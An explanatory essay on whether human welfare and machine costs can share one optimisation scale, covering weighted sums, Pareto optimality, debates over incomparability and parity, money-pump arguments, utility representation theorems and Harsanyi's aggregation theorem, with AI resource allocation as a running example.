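# Human welfare and machine performance on one scale: commensurability in optimisation and AI resource allocation

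## How human welfare enters the same formula as machine performance

Optimisation is the search for the best available option, as defined by a formula. Engineers use it to route parcels, schedule power stations and decide which computer runs which job. Most of these problems involve several conflicting goals. For example, the fastest route is rarely the cheapest. The usual way to reach a single choice is to turn every goal into a number and add the numbers. The sum makes sense only if the goals are commensurable, meaning that they can all be measured in the same unit.

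Few people object to adding goals together in one formula when the goals are speed and cost, but many do when one goal is human health or length of life and another is the running cost or output of a machine. An optimiser that adds the two will accept more illness if the saving in computing costs is large enough. Some philosophers and economists find that intolerable, while others see it as an honest record of what companies and governments already do. The dispute is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has added new cases.

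### Welfare and performance metrics

Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being, including how long it lasts. A patient whose chronic pain stops gains welfare, whether or not anyone else benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* distinguishes welfare from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. The entry also treats health as one part of a person's well-being, so a formula that counts only illness and death leaves out other parts.

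A performance metric measures how well a machine or process runs, such as its throughput (jobs finished per hour), latency (the delay before an answer arrives), energy use or cost. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that the energy an AI system uses per task has lately fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. Yet data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, as more people used AI and took up much more energy-intensive applications such as video generation. So a metric can improve while power stations burn more fuel and pollute the air that people downwind breathe.

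### Weighted sums

An objective function is the formula whose value an optimiser is meant to maximise or minimise. For a courier firm, it might be the total cost of the day's deliveries. But the firm cares about more than cost. Planners at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, for example, balance cost, service quality and reliability. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), written from inside the company, describes the common practice of combining such goals into a single formula before the optimiser runs.

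The simplest formula of this kind is a weighted sum, which multiplies each goal by a number, called its weight, and adds the results. In "cost in euros plus 2 times minutes of delay", the weight on delay is 2. The weights set an exchange rate, which is how much of one goal the optimiser will give up for one unit of another. Here the rate is €2 per minute, so the optimiser will spend up to €2 to bring an order one minute sooner.

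Only the ratio between the weights matters. Weights of 10 and 20 lead to the same deliveries as weights of 1 and 2, so *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) loses no generality by using only positive weights that add up to 1.

Units matter much more. TU Delft's *Multi-objective optimization*, an engineering textbook chapter, warns that a weighted objective function generally needs goals in a comparable unit. Euros and minutes have no common unit, so the weight of 2 in the courier's formula converts minutes to euros, at two euros per minute. If delay is measured in hours and the weight stays at 2, delay almost vanishes from the sum. Managers run into such problems in practice. Ceyhan reports that weights are hard to interpret because scales, units and non-linear trade-offs all affect the resulting decision, so a firm can pay for many rounds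 of tuning and still not get the compromise it wanted.

### One job, two sites

In an invented example, a company has a computing job that needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and can run it at either of two sites. At site A, electricity costs $60 per MWh, and pollution from the power stations that supply it does $50 of damage to people's health per MWh. At site B, electricity costs $80 and the health damage is $10. These figures are realistic in size. The estimates in *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) for all US data centres in 2023 work out at about $86 of electricity and $38 of health damage per MWh.

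The company wants to minimise an objective function equal to the electricity cost plus *w* times the health damage, where *w* is the weight on health. Site A scores 60 + 50*w* and site B scores 80 + 10*w*.

| Dollars per MWh | Site A | Site B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ignored (*w* = 0) | 60 | 80 | A |
| Health at half weight (*w* = 0.5) | 85 | 85 | tie |
| Health at full weight (*w* = 1) | 110 | 90 | B |

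The job goes to A on cost alone, but to B if a dollar of health damage counts the same as a dollar on the electricity bill. The choice flips when health damage has a weight of 0.5, because moving the whole job from A to B adds $2,000 to the bill and avoids $4,000 of health damage. Under the formula, the move is worth making if the company will pay more than 50 cents to avoid a dollar of damage.

A company that leaves health out of its formula gets the same answer as one that gives health a weight of zero, so leaving it out is not neutral. Nobody needs to know the exact weight, because in the table the job goes to B at any weight above 0.5, whether 0.6 or 10.

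Giving health full weight doesn't always favour the healthier site, though. Suppose electricity at B cost $110 instead of $80. Then at *w* = 1 site A scores 110 and site B scores 120, so the job goes to A. The company saves $5,000, and people living near the power stations bear an extra $4,000 worth of illness and early death. Critics who object to putting health into a sum at all have this kind of result in mind. The formula doesn't require the company to compensate the people harmed.

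The dollar figures for health also include a weight. Suppose an analyst calculated them by counting days of illness and pricing each day at $100. The job then causes 50 days of illness at A and 10 at B, and "full weight" means an exchange rate of $100 per day. With electricity at B back at $80, the choice between A and B flips at $50 per day. A company could truthfully report that it counted health costs dollar for dollar, but the most debatable number in the calculation would be the $100 someone chose earlier.

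### Options that no weight selects

An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Sites A and B are both Pareto-optimal, since A is cheaper and B is healthier. A third site, C, with electricity at $85 and health damage of $30, would not be Pareto-optimal, because B is better on both measures. People who disagree about the value of health can still agree to reject C.

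If every weight in a weighted sum is above zero, the option with the best score is always Pareto-optimal, a standard result that *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out. But some Pareto-optimal options never get the best score, whatever the weights. A site D with electricity at $72 and health damage of $32 would be one of them. Its electricity is cheaper than B's and it does less damage to health than A, so most people would consider it a reasonable compromise. But D scores better than A only if *w* is above about 0.67, and better than B only if *w* is below about 0.36, so no value of *w* gives D the best score.

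The gap closes if the company can split the job. Sending 40 MWh to A and 60 to B costs an average of $72 per MWh and does $26 of damage, which is better than D on both measures. Splitting makes the set of possible outcomes convex, meaning that any blend of two possible outcomes is also possible. Under a condition of this kind, each Pareto-optimal option can be reached with some set of weights. Many real choices don't allow blending. A transplant surgeon cannot give one patient 40% of the priority for a liver and another patient the rest, and many engineering problems aren't convex either.

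Health can also enter the calculation as a constraint, a limit that every permitted option must meet whatever its score. Suppose a regulator forbids more than $35 of health damage per MWh, and the company must run the whole job at one site. Site A is ruled out, however cheap its electricity becomes. D is the cheapest of the remaining sites, so the job goes there, even though no weight on health would have selected it. A constraint is therefore not equivalent to a heavy weight, at least when the options are discrete.

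### Adding up welfare

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, described a procedure for calculating with welfare in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). It works out the balance of pleasure and pain that an act brings each person it affects, then adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through this before every decision, only to keep it in view. Nearly a century later, Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* spelled out the procedure's assumption that pleasures and pains stand in definite quantitative relations to one another. Without this, Sidgwick wrote, trying to maximise their sum would be "a mathematical absurdity". Bentham's sum included only pleasures and pains, whereas the two-site formula adds people's health to a company's electricity bill, so it needs Sidgwick's assumption and another about how dollars compare with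 health.

### Two senses of AI resource allocation

"AI resource allocation" can mean AI systems that distribute scarce things among people. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe public agencies in North America that use algorithms to decide which homeless people get housing support first, or which pupils get extra help to keep them from dropping out. Some of these schemes go strictly by rank. With 50 places, 40 people in the most urgent category and 40 in the next, everyone in the first category gets a place, people in the next have a one-in-four chance, and anyone lower down has none. Other schemes give each category a fixed share of the places, so a category with a 40% share gets 20 of the 50, however urgent the other categories are. Such a scheme is not a weighted sum, because the shares divide a budget instead of multiplying goals,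 but someone still has to choose them.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave rental assistance to people facing eviction on a first-come, first-served basis. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system, developed with the county, that instead estimates which of them are most likely to become homeless. The system would have identified 28% of the people whom the existing process overlooked and who became homeless. That figure comes from tests on historical records and a trial alongside the real process, so it is a forecast of the system's potential rather than a count of evictions prevented.

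The same phrase can also refer to the resources that society gives to AI: electricity, money, land, and the risks that come with them. The sums are large. The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025, and expects data centres to go from 485 terawatt-hours of electricity that year to about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's demand. (A terawatt-hour is a million MWh, enough for ten thousand jobs like the invented one.)

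If the two-site job is to train a model, it gives resources to AI. If AI software also chooses the site, then AI is distributing things among people as well, because the software decides which towns get the dirtier air.

Engineers use a single score for both kinds of allocation. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that the planning software in a self-driving car normally picks its path by optimising one weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. One candidate rule for allocating donated livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital.

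### Is there a correct weight?

The decision flips when the weight on health damage is 0.5, but the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the weight should be higher or lower. So the first question is whether there is a correct weight, one that the company could get wrong.

A weight of 1 is a natural choice because the damage is already in dollars, but it preserves any error in the dollar figure, such as a wrong price of $100 for a day of illness. It is also not obvious that a dollar of harm to a bystander should count the same as a dollar of savings to the company that causes it, and some would put the weight above 1 for that reason alone. Wang is more sceptical and holds that in many cases no single set of precise weights is correct. On this view, ethicists could agree on all the values at stake, with complete certainty, and also agree that several different weightings are permissible.

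If there is no correct weight, the job still has to run somewhere. A company that sends it to A makes the same choice that any weight below 0.5 would give, even if its managers refuse on principle to put a number on health. If every defensible weight lies between 0.8 and 1.5, B is better under all of them, and the company doesn't need to choose one. If the defensible weights run from 0.3 to 1.2, A is better under some and B under others. It is then unclear whether the two sites are equally good, or whether neither is better and they aren't equal either.

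## Incommensurable values and incomparable options

If some defensible weights favour site A and others favour site B, it is tempting to say that money and health are incommensurable and that the sum was a mistake from the start. But people use that word for at least three different claims:

- Two values share no unit. No natural unit measures both a dollar of electricity and a day of illness.
- No amount of one value makes up for a loss of the other. However much a company saves, the saving doesn't make up for someone's early death.
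- Two options have no ranking. Neither site is better, and they aren't equally good either.

Values that share no unit are incommensurable, and options that have no ranking are incomparable, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* use "incommensurable" for options that have no ranking. The distinction between the two matters because only a missing ranking would stop an optimiser from finding the best site.

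### Ranking without a unit

Greek mathematicians found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. Yet the diagonal is obviously longer, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. The philosopher Ruth Chang makes the same point about values in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 essay collection. One act can be morally better than another even if it makes no sense to call it 2.34 units better.

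Chang adds that every comparison is made in some respect, which Chang calls its covering value. Cheese is a better housewarming gift than chalk, and oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy, even though both pairs are proverbial mismatches. Likewise, site A is better with respect to cost and site B with respect to health. The question of which site is better is incomplete until the person asking it explains what the choice is supposed to achieve.

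People can see that an outstanding instance of one value is better than a feeble instance of another without a conversion rate between the two. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Chang's work, Mozart is plainly more creative than a really bad sculptor, even though creativity in music and creativity in sculpture have no common measure. Likewise, if a company could save one cent on its electricity bill by giving a thousand people bronchitis, its managers wouldn't need a price for bronchitis to know that they shouldn't.

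Extreme pairs like these prove only that some options are comparable. They leave open whether Mozart and Michelangelo are, or sites A and B.

### Losses that nothing makes up for

On its stronger reading, the claim that no amount of money makes up for a loss of health means that any amount of health, however small, is worth more than any amount of money. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation trumping. If health trumps money, B is better than A because it does less damage to health. So someone who thinks that no saving could justify a single early death has ranked the options.

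On the weaker reading, which Griffin called irreplaceability, even the right choice can involve a loss that its benefits don't make up for. A person who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Similarly, cheaper computing doesn't compensate a child who develops asthma, even if the company sent the job to the better site. Such regret is compatible with a complete ranking, so it isn't evidence that the options were incomparable.

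### The small-improvement argument

Some pairs seem to resist ranking even when people know exactly what they are comparing and in what respect. Raz's example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if the two were equally good, a slightly improved version of the legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Chang named this pattern the small-improvement argument, although similar arguments about preferences go back to the 1950s. It has three premises, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

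1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B, just as anyone taller than one of two equally tall people is taller than both. By premise 1, neither is better than the other, so none of the three familiar relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

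Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who could either leave for England and fight with the Free French or stay with his mother, who needed his help. Suppose that neither option is better, and that the crossing to England then turns out to be slightly more comfortable than the student expected. Joining is now a little better than it was, but it would be bizarre if that settled the matter. If the options had been equally good, any improvement to one would have settled it, so they were not equally good.

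The agony of a choice doesn't by itself show that the options are incomparable. In *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The same consideration applies to both options, so they may be equally bad.

A choice about electricity can resemble the student's. Suppose a grid operator has one spare connection for the coming year. A hospital would use it as a second supply for its operating theatres, which would avoid cancelling about 20 routine operations. A research group would use it to run its cluster, a set of linked computers, for 1,000 hours in search of a drug for a rare liver disease. If the hospital needed the connection for intensive care, the choice would be easy. As it is, many people would think hard and conclude that neither use is better. If the two uses were exactly equal, running the cluster for 1,001 hours instead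 of 1,000 would make it the better choice. Few people would accept that one extra hour decides who gets the connection.

A weighted sum cannot reproduce this pattern because it gives each option one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The two sites tied at $85 when health had half weight, but a one-cent cut in the price of electricity at A would send the whole job there. Every single-number score depends on the assumption that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Economists call this assumption completeness.

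John Broome, a philosopher and economist, pictures the disagreement by holding one option fixed and lining up versions of the other from worst to best. Suppose everyone agrees that the hospital should get the connection if the cluster would run for only 10 hours, and that the cluster should get it if it would run for 8,000. There is a zone in between where neither seems better. If the zone contains only one version of the cluster, that version is equal to the hospital. If the small-improvement argument works, the zone contains more than one, because 1,000 and 1,001 hours both fall inside it.

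### What is true inside the zone

The simplest view is that the zone is a product of ignorance. On this view, there is an exact number of hours, say 1,412, at which the cluster is just as good as the hospital, but nobody knows it. In that case the hospital is better than 1,000 hours of computing, and premise 1 is false. If the number were 1,000, premise 1 would be true but premise 3 would be false, because the extra hour would make the cluster the better option. This explanation is reasonable for the liver drug, whose chances of success are unknown, but less convincing for Sartre's student, who could know everything about both futures and still hesitate. Derek Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that some comparisons are imprecise in themselves, and that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

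Broome thinks instead that "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. For some in between, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that 1,000 hours of computing is better than the hospital's second supply. If so, premises 1 and 3 aren't true, but premise 2 is. The view is attractive because everyone has to accept vagueness anyway, and if it explains the hard cases, we don't need to posit a more mysterious failure of comparison.

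Broome also tried to prove that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist. The proof relies on a "collapsing principle", which says that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Broome meant the principle to hold for other comparisons too, such as "heavier than". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the crown is already part of the statue. The original bronze certainly isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't clearly false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier. But the same reasoning implies that the original bronze plus the crown is heavier than the statue. The statue would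 then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. The proof therefore fails, though Broome may still be right about the hard cases.

Raz accepts the premises and concludes that the options are incomparable. He also has a separate reason to believe in incomparability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to Raz, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz's argument also seems to fit the operator badly, because people can run a grid well while comparing operations with computing time.

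Chang also accepts all three premises and agrees that A and B aren't equally good. But in *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) rejects the further assumption that two things can compare only as better, worse or equally good. For Chang, options can also be on a par, which means that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang therefore calls options "incomparable" only if no positive relation holds between them, and in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argues that there are no such options.

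The main argument for parity again uses Mozart as an example. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. A line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, could run from Michelangelo down to the really bad one. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and the next, all the way to Michelangelo. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth relation, parity.

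Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but after enough removals no heap remains. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument goes wrong in the same way, because "is comparable with" is itself vague. Chang denies this, and also denies that the hard cases are merely vague. She argues that people can settle by stipulation whether a borderline bald man is bald, leaving nothing to discuss, but if they settle by stipulation whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, they can still ask whether they settled it correctly. Dorr and colleagues find the contrast unconvincing because whether a career counts as "good" is vague on anyone's view, yet disagreements about that seem just as substantial.

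They themselves hold that comparability is part of the logic of words such as "better", so the three premises can never all be true. They appeal first to ordinary inferences. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better" sounds plainly valid, but if the two papers were incomparable, the first half would be true and the second half false.

Another objection to the small-improvement argument uses the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose there is a row of clarinet careers, from excellent down to miserable, each paying $10 a year less than the one before. If the small-improvement argument works, it should work anywhere in the row, so for every pair of neighbours there should be some legal career that is incomparable with both. But somewhere in the row, a good career is next to one that isn't good. If the legal career that is supposed to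 be incomparable with these two is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't. If it isn't good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

Defenders of incomparability could claim that the argument fails only at that one point in the row, but this looks arbitrary. Or they could deny that good careers are always better than careers that aren't good, which is hard to believe. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects this argument and maintains that incomparability is possible.

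If comparability always holds, the small-improvement argument must be persuasive for some reason other than being sound. Dorr and colleagues attribute its appeal partly to vagueness and partly to a change of precision halfway through. The chair of a hiring committee can say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would then have decided the matter. At that level of precision, 1,000 and 1,001 hours of computing are also equally good, so premise 2 is false. Someone who insists that the extra hour is an improvement has moved to a finer scale, on which premise 2 is true but premises 1 and 3 can't both be true.

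Even if their argument is right, it gives the company choosing between sites A and B little help. It implies that one site is better or the two are equal, but which of these is true may still be vague. If the defensible weights run from 0.3 to 1.2, the logic of "better" doesn't narrow that range.

### Choosing without a ranking

The operator still has to connect either the hospital or the cluster, and whether that choice can be justified depends on the standard. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a strict standard, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, from a looser one, which requires only that no alternative be better. If the hospital and the cluster are incomparable, neither meets the strict standard and both meet the looser one. Raz accepts the looser standard, since there are good reasons for each option and either choice is therefore reasonable.

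Chang thinks that a choice between options can be justified only by how they compare in the respect that matters to the choice. Suppose a judge gives first prize in a piano competition to Anastice, and Beatrice demands to know why. Chang argues that the answer has to be about how the two compare in musical talent, and that if they can't be compared in that respect, no answer will do. Parity is meant to make justification possible where options seem incomparable, because options on a par can be compared. Chang adds that a person who faces options on a par can create a new reason to stick with one by committing to it. Chang has also applied this idea to the design of AI.

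Risk adds a further difficulty, as a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. Suppose the operator will toss a coin to decide who gets the connection. Under plan X, heads gives it to the cluster with one extra hour, and tails gives it to the hospital with some equally small improvement. Under plan Y, heads gives it to the hospital and tails to the cluster, with no improvement. Both plans give the cluster and the hospital the same chance, but X adds an improvement whoever wins, so it looks better. Yet however the coin lands, the outcome of X isn't better than the outcome of Y, because such a small improvement is never enough to make one recipient a better choice than the other. Hare recommends X. Anyone who agrees has to accept that a plan can be the right choice even though its outcome is certain not to be better.

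### Money pumps

A practical objection to incomplete preferences is that they may allow someone to lose money through a series of choices that each looked reasonable, which decision theorists call a money pump. The classic version involves preferences that run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean who charges a new professor $20 at a time to exchange one contract for another that the professor prefers. After three exchanges, the professor is back at the first contract and $60 poorer.

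Incomplete preferences don't need a circle. Suppose the operator has agreed to connect the cluster for 1,001 hours (A+), and that the following offers arrive:

1. The operator can switch to the hospital (B). A+ isn't better than B, so the operator may accept.
2. The operator can switch to the cluster for 1,000 hours (A). B isn't better than A, so the operator may accept again.
3. For a small fee, the operator can go back to 1,001 hours. A+ is better than A, so the operator pays.

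The operator now has the original agreement, minus the fee, and could repeat the trades. Someone with a complete ranking would have refused one of them. If A+ is better than B, they would refuse the first trade. If it isn't, B is at least as good as A+ and therefore better than A, so they would refuse the second.

But the operator was only permitted, not required, to make the first two trades. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay disputing the claim that advanced AI agents must have complete preferences, builds on this point by proposing a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up 1,001 hours, the operator refuses 1,000 hours at step 2 and stays with the hospital. This involves no sacrifice, because the operator didn't prefer A to B. The essay argues that an agent can always follow the rule without acting against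 its preferences if it knows in advance which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has no inconsistencies among the preferences it does have.

Broome similarly holds that choosing law over music is also a decision against any worse career in music. A person who later takes the worse career may have changed their mind, and their choices are puzzling only if they endorse both decisions at once.

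The essay's rule conflicts with an assumption that Gustafsson makes, namely that an option given up earlier is a sunk cost. At step 2 the 1,001 hours are gone, and on this view a rational choice should depend only on what is still available. On this assumption, Gustafsson constructs a pump that forces the agent to pay. Suppose you have an apple and have no ranking between it and an orange, even if one of them costs you a cent or two. You will receive up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the game:

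1. Keep the apple and pay one cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay two cents.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent.

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the apple for free. But Gustafsson reasons backwards from offer 4, which you might accept because you don't prefer the apple to an orange that costs a cent. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks paying for an orange you could have had for free, and it can't lead to anything you prefer to the free orange. So if you are cautious, you accept offer 3. At offer 2, you are then choosing between the apple minus two cents and the free orange, and you might pick either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks paying two cents for the apple, and it can't lead to anything you prefer to paying one cent for it. So you accept offer 1 and pay a cent for an apple you already had.

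The rule about rejected options defeats this pump as well. If you reach offer 4, you have already turned down a free orange, so you won't pay for one, and you keep the apple. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may take past refusals into account. Considering sunk costs is usually a mistake because it leads people to pick something worse for the sake of what they have already lost. The rule never does that, since it only applies when the agent prefers neither option to the other. An agent with incomplete preferences can then avoid these traps, as long as it remembers what it has turned down.

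## When several values can be represented by one number

An optimiser that gives every option a single score must rank all the options against each other, although an agent can function without a complete ranking. In the 1950s economists worked out which rankings a single score can reproduce.

### From a ranking to a score

A score represents a ranking if one option scores at least as high as another in exactly the cases where it is at least as good. When the options form a list, even an endless one, the ranking must be complete. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. In the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean builds the score by taking the options one at a time and giving each a number that fits its place among those already scored. Such a number always exists because there is another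 number between any two.

Health, time and electricity can vary continuously, though, so no list can contain every possible amount. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu added a third condition, continuity. Roughly, if one option is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change to either. Debreu showed that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles of goods can always be represented by a numerical score. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Mandler (2020) restates the exact condition in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*. There must be a list of options such that, whenever x is better than y, some option on the list ranks between them or level with one of them.

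Such a score only ranks the options. Any change that keeps their order, such as squaring a set of positive scores, produces an equally valid score, so 80 against 40 doesn't mean that one option is twice as good as the other.

A score can take forms other than a weighted sum. Debreu found in 1960 that with three or more goals, the score can be a sum of separate parts, one per goal, if the trade-offs within any group of goals never depend on the levels of the others. Suppose a courier firm cares about cost, delay and injuries to its riders. If it would pay €2 to save a minute when injuries are rare but only 50 cents when they are common, no such sum fits its preferences. When such a sum does fit, its parts can be nonlinear, so the tenth minute of delay may count for more than the first. A weighted sum of euros, minutes and injuries also requires the exchange rates between them to stay the same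 at every level.

### Strict priority has no score

Suppose a company compares sites on health first and uses money only to break ties. This strict priority gives a complete and transitive ranking, but if health varies continuously, no score represents that ranking, as Debreu also showed. Dean's slides give a short proof. Let *h* be the level of people's health, let the company save either $1 or $2, and suppose that some score does represent the ranking.

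1. At any level *h*, saving $2 is better than saving $1, so it has a higher score. The two scores mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
2. At any higher level of health, even saving $1 is better than saving $2 at *h*. So the interval for the higher level lies entirely above the interval for *h*.
3. Every level of health therefore has an interval of its own, and no two overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so every level of health has a fraction of its own.
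4. But it is possible to write all the fractions in a list, and impossible to do so for all the levels on a continuous scale. There aren't enough fractions to go round, so the score can't exist.

The ranking fails the continuity condition. Any extra health, however small, outweighs the second dollar, but when the extra health reaches zero, the second dollar determines the ranking. No fixed weight on health can reproduce this. At $1 million per unit of health, for example, a dollar outweighs any gain smaller than a millionth of a unit.

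The result depends on health having no smallest unit. If the company counts illness in whole days, and its bill never varies by more than $10,000, a weight of $10,001 per day reproduces strict priority for health. Mandler also warns against assuming that a ranking is complicated because no single number can represent it. Two functions, consulted in order, completely describe the company's ranking.

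### Several scores that must agree

The hospital and cluster cases cast doubt on the completeness condition, which some of the theory's founders also doubted. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" whether the assumption was appropriate. Robert Aumann, who first worked out the theory without completeness, found the condition "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

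An incomplete ranking can have a set of scores instead of one. Option x is then at least as good as y only if every score in the set agrees. For the company with two sites, the set could contain one score for each defensible weight on health, from 0.3 to 1.2. (Lower is better, because the scores are costs.)

| Cost plus weighted health damage, dollars per MWh | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
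| Site A | 75 | 120 |
| Site B | 83 | 92 |
| Site C | 94 | 121 |

C is worse than both A and B at every weight. A is better than B at some weights and worse at others, so the ranking leaves those two unranked. Checking the two extreme weights is enough because each site's score rises at a steady rate as the weight grows. If electricity at A becomes one cent cheaper, A improves at every weight but is still worse than B at a weight of 1.2. The two sites therefore remain unranked, which is the small-improvement pattern.

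Any transitive ranking can be represented by a set of scores, even if it leaves some options uncompared. The mathematics is harder when options involve risk, because each score for a gamble must also equal the probability-weighted average of the scores for its outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the natural continuity condition guarantees such a set for simpler spaces of options but not for all spaces.

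### Harsanyi's theorem

So far, a single decision-maker has ranked the options. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how a society should rank options when each member has their own ranking. He concluded that it should use a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and he derived this without assuming that utilities should be added.

The premises concern lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed four axioms for ranking lotteries: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate. Continuity here means that if a banana ranks between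 chocolate and an apple, some gamble on chocolate and an apple is exactly as good as the banana.

If a person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that lotteries with higher average utility rank higher. If chocolate has utility 1 and the apple 0, and the person considers the banana as good as a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of the apple, then the banana has utility 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but everything else about the scale follows from the person's ranking.

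Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises for a fixed, finite population:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual obeys the axioms.
2. The ranking by how good they are overall obeys the axioms too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

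The overall ranking therefore has a utility equal to a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with every weight positive. Harsanyi wrote about what individuals and society prefer rather than what is good for them, but the mathematics is the same.

Other formulas can violate premise 3. Suppose a city multiplies Ana's and Ben's utilities because it wants to favour equal outcomes. One programme gives each of them 4 for certain. Another tosses a coin and gives 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The product is 16 for the first programme and 0 for the second, whichever way the coin lands, so the city picks the first. But the coin toss gives Ana and Ben 5 each on average, so it is better for both of them, and the city's choice violates premise 3. Adding the utilities avoids this problem. More generally, premise 3 makes the overall score depend only on the individuals' utilities. When a coin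 decides between two lotteries, each person's utility is the average of their utilities from the two lotteries, and the overall score is the average of the two overall scores. Only a linear formula always produces that average score from the averaged utilities.

A similar result holds under weaker premises. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small departures from premise 3 lead to a formula close to a weighted sum. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop completeness, so both individuals and society can leave options unranked. For a finite population, they still get a sum, although its terms are no longer ordinary numbers. So someone who believes that some options are incomparable can't reject the theorem for that reason alone.

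A better way to avoid the conclusion is to reject premise 3. An egalitarian can say that the coin toss is worse, even though both people prefer it in advance, because it is certain to leave one of them with nothing. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* takes the opposite side. (CEV is a proposal to build an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it were better informed.) It warns that an AI with an extra term for equality might choose something that all of humanity rejects. That is true, but it won't trouble an egalitarian who already accepts that unanimous preference under risk can be mistaken.

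The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen also wanted a formula that responds to how unequally welfare is spread. Harsanyi replied that people who find the sum too inegalitarian should drop the premise linking society to individuals, rather than the axioms of rational choice. He added that dropping that premise would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

### What the sum adds up

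The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The axioms allow an analyst to measure Ana's utility from 0 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 100, and the weights have to change with the units. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of a unit means something. Deciding whether relief from asthma matters more to Ana than a secure job matters to Ben requires a comparison between two people, which the theorem doesn't provide.

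Harsanyi thought people's welfare could be compared and offered a separate argument for giving everyone's welfare equal weight. In this argument, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society and ranks options from that position. The observer still has to judge how being one person compares with being another.

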